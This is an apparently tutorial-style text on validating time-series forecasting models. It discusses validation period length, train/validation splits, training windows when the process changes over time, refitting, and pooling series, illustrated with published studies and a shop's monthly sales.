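Picking the better model most of the time is easier than showing that it is better. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how long a validation period must be for a given reduction in MSE to be significant at the 5% level. Ashley simulated a million pairs of error series from equally accurate models and found the ratio between their MSEs that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. An observed ratio has to be higher than this to count as significant:

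| Correlation between the models' errors | 10 observations | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9, and each error also has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

A 20% reduction in MSE, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, is significant after a little more than 40 observations in the third row, 160 in the second, and more than 160 in the other two. The last row matters for forecasts several steps ahead, whose errors overlap and so tend to persist. Occasional extreme errors raise the thresholds too, but hardly at all when the two models' errors are closely correlated.

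Ashley concludes that validation periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate, and that detecting a 20% reduction in forecast error typically takes more than 100. The second figure is somewhat too high for closely correlated errors, because Ashley treats a ratio of 1.21 as a 21% reduction when it is a 17% reduction.

Even a long validation period can be too short to show whether one model forecasts better than another. Guerard and Thomakos forecast the quarterly growth of the Dow Jones share index over 96 quarters, or 24 years. Their small time-series model had a mean squared error 8% lower than a forecast of constant growth and 16% lower than a forecast of no change, but neither improvement was significant at the 5% level.

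The other example compares two models of American wheat consumption over only 16 quarters, one using wheat prices from Kansas City and the other using prices from Chicago. The Kansas City model's MSE was 19% lower, and because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99, the difference looked significant. But both models made one very large error, in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the difference was 15% and no longer clearly significant. A forecaster with a short validation period should therefore look at the individual errors as well as their average.

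These thresholds apply to claims about which model is better, but a shop ordering stock must choose a model even if it can't prove the choice right. A wrong choice also matters less when the candidates are similar. Cerqueira and colleagues found that the model chosen by validation was seldom the best of the 50 but was typically almost as accurate, though the gap was larger in their shorter series.

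### An experiment with disjoint periods

Withholding data also has drawbacks when the forecaster uses validation errors to sort series into groups. López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, randomly divide a collection of series into a chosen number of clusters and fit one global model to each. They then move every series to the cluster whose model forecasts it with the lowest mean absolute error, refit the models, and repeat until the models stop changing. Finally, they refit each cluster's model to the training and validation periods together.

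In their main experiments the two periods overlapped almost completely, so they assigned series by in-sample error. They consider this reliable for linear global models but warn that a complex model can reach zero in-sample error by overfitting and then forecast badly. If each model reproduced its own cluster's series exactly, every series would also have zero error in its current cluster, and the random starting clusters would never change. Their remedy is to make the periods disjoint.

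They tested the remedy on series simulated from three autoregressions, each with 12 lags. The global models were linear regressions, also with 12 lags. The last 24 observations of each series formed the test period. In the overlapping version, both fitting and assignment used everything before the test period except the first 12 values, which served only as lags. In the disjoint version, the last 12 observations before the test period were used only for validation.

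The table compares the two versions' average results over 200 simulations. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with the true groups. It counts the pairs of series that the clusters and the true groups both put together or both keep apart, then adjusts the result so that random clusters score about 0 and perfect ones score 1.

| Length of series | Series per group | Agreement, overlapping | Agreement, disjoint | Forecast error (MAE), overlapping | Forecast error (MAE), disjoint |
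|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 1.185 | 1.237 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 1.147 | 1.165 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.898 | 0.777 | 1.197 | 1.210 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.921 | 0.877 | 1.181 | 1.176 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 1.219 | 1.207 |

With five series per group, making the periods disjoint lowered agreement from 0.933 to 0.744 at length 100 and from 0.898 to 0.777 at length 400. López-Oriona and colleagues attribute the loss to having fewer observations both for fitting and for assigning series. At length 400, shorter training can't explain much of the loss, because training rows per series fell only from 364 to 352. The errors available for assigning each series fell from 364 to 12. The disjoint version had 12 errors per series at every length, which is consistent with its agreement barely improving between lengths 200 and 1,000.

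Even at length 100, shorter training was probably the smaller problem. A cluster with the right five series had 260 training rows instead of 320 to estimate 13 coefficients. By the regression formula, that raises the expected squared error only from 1.04 to 1.05 times the noise variance.

Withholding data reduced forecast accuracy much less than it reduced agreement. With five series per group, the disjoint version's forecast error was 4.4% higher at length 100, 1.1% higher at length 400, and slightly lower at length 1,000. The final refit included the withheld observations, and many misplaced series presumably went to a cluster whose model forecast them almost as well. Even at length 100, the disjoint version did far better than a separate model for each series, which had an error of 1.670.

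Linear models fitted to so many rows hardly overfit, so this experiment measures the harm from separating the periods but not the benefit, which should appear with flexible models. López-Oriona and colleagues ran another experiment with random forests, which average the forecasts of many trees, but they used only disjoint periods, so it can't show how much worse the in-sample version would have done.

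### Where to split the series

Theory gives little guidance on how many months to withhold. *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits* (2025) compares models of how an individual learns from a sequence of choices, and notes that no theoretical recommendation exists for where to place a single split in such data. The paper's alternative, an AIC-style penalty, needs no split, but it includes a constant that the researcher must also set by trial.

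Forecasters commonly fit their models to at least the first two thirds of a series. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, find that studies rarely explain the choice. They trace one argument for a long training period to the econometrician Kenneth West, who showed that for some comparisons between non-nested models, estimation error stops affecting the test in large samples. A researcher who trains on around 90% of the data can probably ignore that error. The argument is of little help with sixty monthly observations, because the remaining 10% covers only six months.

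Suppose again that the candidates have 2 and 12 parameters, and that leaving out the ten extra predictors raises the unexplained variance from 1 to 1.5. By the regression formula, the larger model is then clearly the better choice for forecasting next year.

| Months withheld | Expected error, 2 parameters | Expected error, 12 parameters | Relative standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
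| None | 1.55 | 1.26 | |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 58% |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.34 | 41% |
| 24 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 29% |
| 30 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 26% |

Lengthening the validation period from 12 to 24 months reduces the noise by less than a third but removes more than two thirds of the larger model's lead. With 30 months withheld, the wrong model has the lower expected error. Twelve months is a reasonable compromise here, and a seasonal product needs at least that much. With long series or very small models, the forecaster can withhold more.

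Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no arrangement of training and validation periods avoids the conflict if training always comes first. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the series in the smallest training set and $\beta$ the share that the forecaster uses for validation at least once. Then

$$\alpha+\beta\le 1.$$

$\alpha+\beta$ is limited because the model for the first validated month can train only on earlier months, and the validated months all fall in that month or later. If each target takes $H$ steps to complete, the limit falls to $1-H/T$ for a series of $T$ rows. With sixty rows and targets twelve months ahead, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can add up to at most 0.8.

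Rolling origins lengthen the average training set but not the shortest. Suppose the forecaster validates on the last 24 of the 60 months. With a single split, they fit every model to the first 36 months. Two origins, each followed by a year of validation, use training sets of 36 and 48 months, an average of 42. Moving the origin one month at a time for one-step forecasts raises the average to 47.5. The longer training sets reduce the tendency to favour simple models, but rolling the origin adds no months for validation.

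The only way to get past Li's limit is to train on months later than some of the validation months, as cross-validation does. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses cross-validation because a short series would otherwise leave either too few evaluation points or erratic fits. It predicts each year's forecast errors from a model fitted to all the other years. With twenty years of data, each fit would use nineteen years, and all twenty would be used for evaluation. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise recommend K-fold cross-validation for short series and rolling origins for longer ones, provided the forecaster allows for change over time and correlated errors.

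Later data do more harm when they are closer to the validated observations. In one of Li's examples, which used pure noise, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes should have been zero. Cross-validation on shuffled rows gave 0.32, and cross-validation in blocks gave 0.004, although both used the same amount of later data. Blocks don't correct for drift, however, as the example of steadily rising sales showed.

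Brooks and colleagues point to two remedies for the practice of trying several split points and reporting the most favourable one. Hansen and Timmermann adjust the significance test to account for the search, and Rossi and Inoue propose a similar correction. A forecaster with one series can instead settle on one split point before fitting any models.

### When old data become misleading

If the process changes over time, old months can make a model worse, and the best training window depends on the model. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) derive a three-part bound on forecast error beyond the unavoidable noise. The first part is the error of the best model of the chosen form, which shrinks as the form becomes more flexible. The second is estimation error, which grows with flexibility and shrinks with more data. The third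 measures how far the process has moved since the oldest data in the training window. They also prove that, in the worst case, no fitting method can avoid this third part.

In one of their examples, the slope of a relationship changes by a small amount $\eta$ each period, and the relationship also has a curve of size $\gamma$ that a straight line can't fit. For a training window of $k$ periods, and ignoring constants, the bounds are

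$$\text{straight line: }\gamma^2+\frac{1}{k}+k\eta,\qquad \text{flexible curve: }k^{-2/3}+k\eta.$$

The best windows are about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for the line and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for the curve. If $\eta$ is 0.0001, these are roughly 100 and 250 periods. If $\eta$ is 0.01, they are roughly 10 and 16, and the flexible curve loses much of its advantage because so little relevant data remain. The bound favours the curve only when $\eta$ is small compared with $\gamma^5$. A forecaster who fixes the window before comparing models may therefore reject a model that would have performed best with a different window.

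Capponi and colleagues looked for this pattern in the returns of 17 American industries from 1990 to 2016. For more than half of the industries in each of three recessions, a linear model fitted to the last 64 months forecast better than a random forest fitted to all earlier data. That comparison changes both the model and the window. Comparing random forests alone isolates the effect of the window, and in some other years the forest fitted to 64 months did better than the one fitted to the full history in at least half of the industries.

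The age of the validation data matters too. Capponi and colleagues set aside a fifth of each month's trading days for validation. They then chose among many models and training windows, using validation data from different past periods. The table gives the out-of-sample $R^2$ of the chosen models, measured against a forecast of zero.

| Validation data | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
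|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All earlier months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Window chosen for each comparison | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |

Over the whole period, choosing models on the last 32 months gave about half the $R^2$ of choosing them on all earlier months. Even in a changing market, the noise of a short validation window did more harm than the old data in a long one. The 1990 recession is an apparent exception, but it is weak evidence because the record begins in September 1987, so the 32-month window left out only the record's first one to five months. From July 1990 onwards, the omitted months included October 1987, when the stock market crashed.

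The method in the last row compares models in pairs and averages the difference between their squared errors over windows of every length. If a long window's average differs from a shorter window's by more than noise would explain, the method treats the excess as a sign that the older data are out of date. It then uses the window with the smallest combined estimate of noise and staleness. The gain over using all earlier months is modest, from 0.043 to 0.049. With one sales figure a month, only the largest changes would stand out from the noise, so a shop's forecaster would do better to drop old months only for a known reason, such as a change of location.

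### Refitting on all the data

Once the forecaster has chosen a model, refitting it to all sixty months removes the extra error in the final forecasts that came from fitting it to only forty-eight. A 12-parameter model's expected error falls from 1.34 back to 1.26. The withheld months are also the most recent, so without refitting, the model would miss the latest year of any trend or change.

If twelve noisy months led the forecaster to choose the wrong model, refitting it with more data will only improve the estimates of its parameters. Refitting also does not remove the bias towards simple models, which arises because the forecaster compared the candidates using shorter training periods. For regressions, the formula gives a rough correction. Multiplying the 12-parameter model's validation error by 1.26/1.34, or about 0.93, estimates what the error would have been with 60 training months.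 The corresponding factor for the 2-parameter model is 0.99. This correction relies on the formula's assumptions and does not remove the noise.

Refitting a neural network to the full series takes more care than refitting a regression. A number of training steps that worked well on 48 months may be wrong for 60, and new random starting weights can produce a noticeably different network, with no withheld months left to check it. Averaging several refitted networks reduces the risk from the starting weights.

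### Forecasting from the earliest possible origin

Reserving two thirds of a series for the first fit discards forecasts the models could have made earlier. Brooks and colleagues instead tested starting as soon as the largest model has enough observations to fit, then forecasting one step at a time and refitting at every step. Because early forecasts are based on few observations and are therefore inaccurate, Brooks and colleagues also tried giving them less weight. One scheme divides each squared error by the value expected if the regression is correct, which is the noise variance plus the regression formula's term for error in the estimated coefficients. Simpler schemes increase the weight with the number of training observations or its logarithm.

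They simulated six processes, including a random walk with drift, an autoregression with four lags, and regressions on outside predictors. Each process in turn generated the data, and the methods chose among the six corresponding models in 10,000 simulations. The table shows how often each method chose the true model, averaged over the six processes.

| Observations | Forecasts of the last third only | Forecasts from the earliest origin | Earliest origin, logarithmic weights |
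|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38% | 70% | 71% |
| 25 | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| 50 | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 250 | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Starting early brings nearly all of the gain, and weighting adds about one percentage point. The advantage over the split is largest in very short series and small once a series reaches 250 observations.

In one important exception to the averages, the split chose the four-lag autoregression 96% of the time when it was the true model and there were 25 observations, against 81% for the earliest origin and 87% with logarithmic weights. At the first origin, the autoregression has five coefficients and five observations, so it fits them perfectly and then forecasts badly. Those early errors count against it even though its later forecasts are good. This is an extreme case of the lean towards simple models, and here the weights do help.

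The split has the opposite weakness of sometimes choosing too large a model. When the random walk was the true model, the split chose the larger autoregression 23% of the time with 25 observations and 15% of the time with 250, while starting the forecasts early almost never did. This agrees with the large-sample theory, in which forecasting a fixed share of the series resembles AIC and forecasting nearly all of it resembles BIC.

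The results measure how often a method finds the true model, but in short series a simpler model can forecast better than the true one. The models with outside predictors also used those predictors' true future values. The simulations are good evidence for using more origins, but for these two reasons they do not show how much doing so would improve forecasts.

Brooks and colleagues also applied the methods to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 1982. The random walk had the lowest MSE for all three currency pairs with every method, so neither starting the comparison earlier nor using weights changed the choice of model, but they did change how certain it looked. For the pound against the dollar, the random walk's lead over a model that uses the past values of several economic series was clearly significant when the comparison began early and included about 100 forecasts, but far from significant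 when it included only the last 36.

For the shop, the earliest usable origin is later than these simulations suggest. The seasonal line needs at least 14 months of data to have more observations than parameters, and its first forecasts a year ahead would be very erratic. Starting at month 24 and giving the early origins somewhat less weight is a sensible compromise.

### Pooling series and comparing fewer candidates

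A shop with many products can reduce both problems by pooling their data. In another experiment by López-Oriona and colleagues, with four-lag autoregressions and series of 20 observations, separate models for each series had an average forecast error of 1.073. Clustering the series and fitting one global model to each cluster reduced the error to 0.942 when each true group had 50 series. A single global model for all three groups did no better than the separate models, with an error of 1.075. With 400 observations per series, the separate and clustered models both had an error of 0.925, while the single global model's error was still 1.076. Pooling helps most when series are short, but only if the pooled series behave alike or the model is flexible enough to allow for their differences.

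Pooling can also make the choice less noisy if the forecaster chooses one form of model for all the products and averages its errors over them. A hundred products with 12 independent errors each would reduce the relative standard error of the MSE from 41% to 4%. Products in the same shop rarely have independent errors, since bad weather or a road closure affects all of them. If the errors of any two products had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 21%, and adding more products would hardly reduce it. Part of this shared noise cancels when the forecaster compares models on the same months. Choosing separately for each product loses the benefit of pooling, as happened when López-Oriona and colleagues assigned each series by its own 12 errors.

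Comparing fewer candidates makes the winner's validation error less misleading without withholding more data. If equally good candidates have 12-month scores whose noise has a correlation of 0.9, the winner's validation error will be about 11% too low with three candidates and 24% too low with twenty. Comparing fewer candidates improves the choice itself less. In the guarantee that Capponi and colleagues prove for their method, the allowance for searching grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the allowance for noise falls in proportion to the amount of validation data.

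The forecaster should shorten the list of candidate models before looking at any validation errors, and keep a simple benchmark on it. The shop can drop the bending line at once and compare the other two candidates by AICc, without withholding any months.
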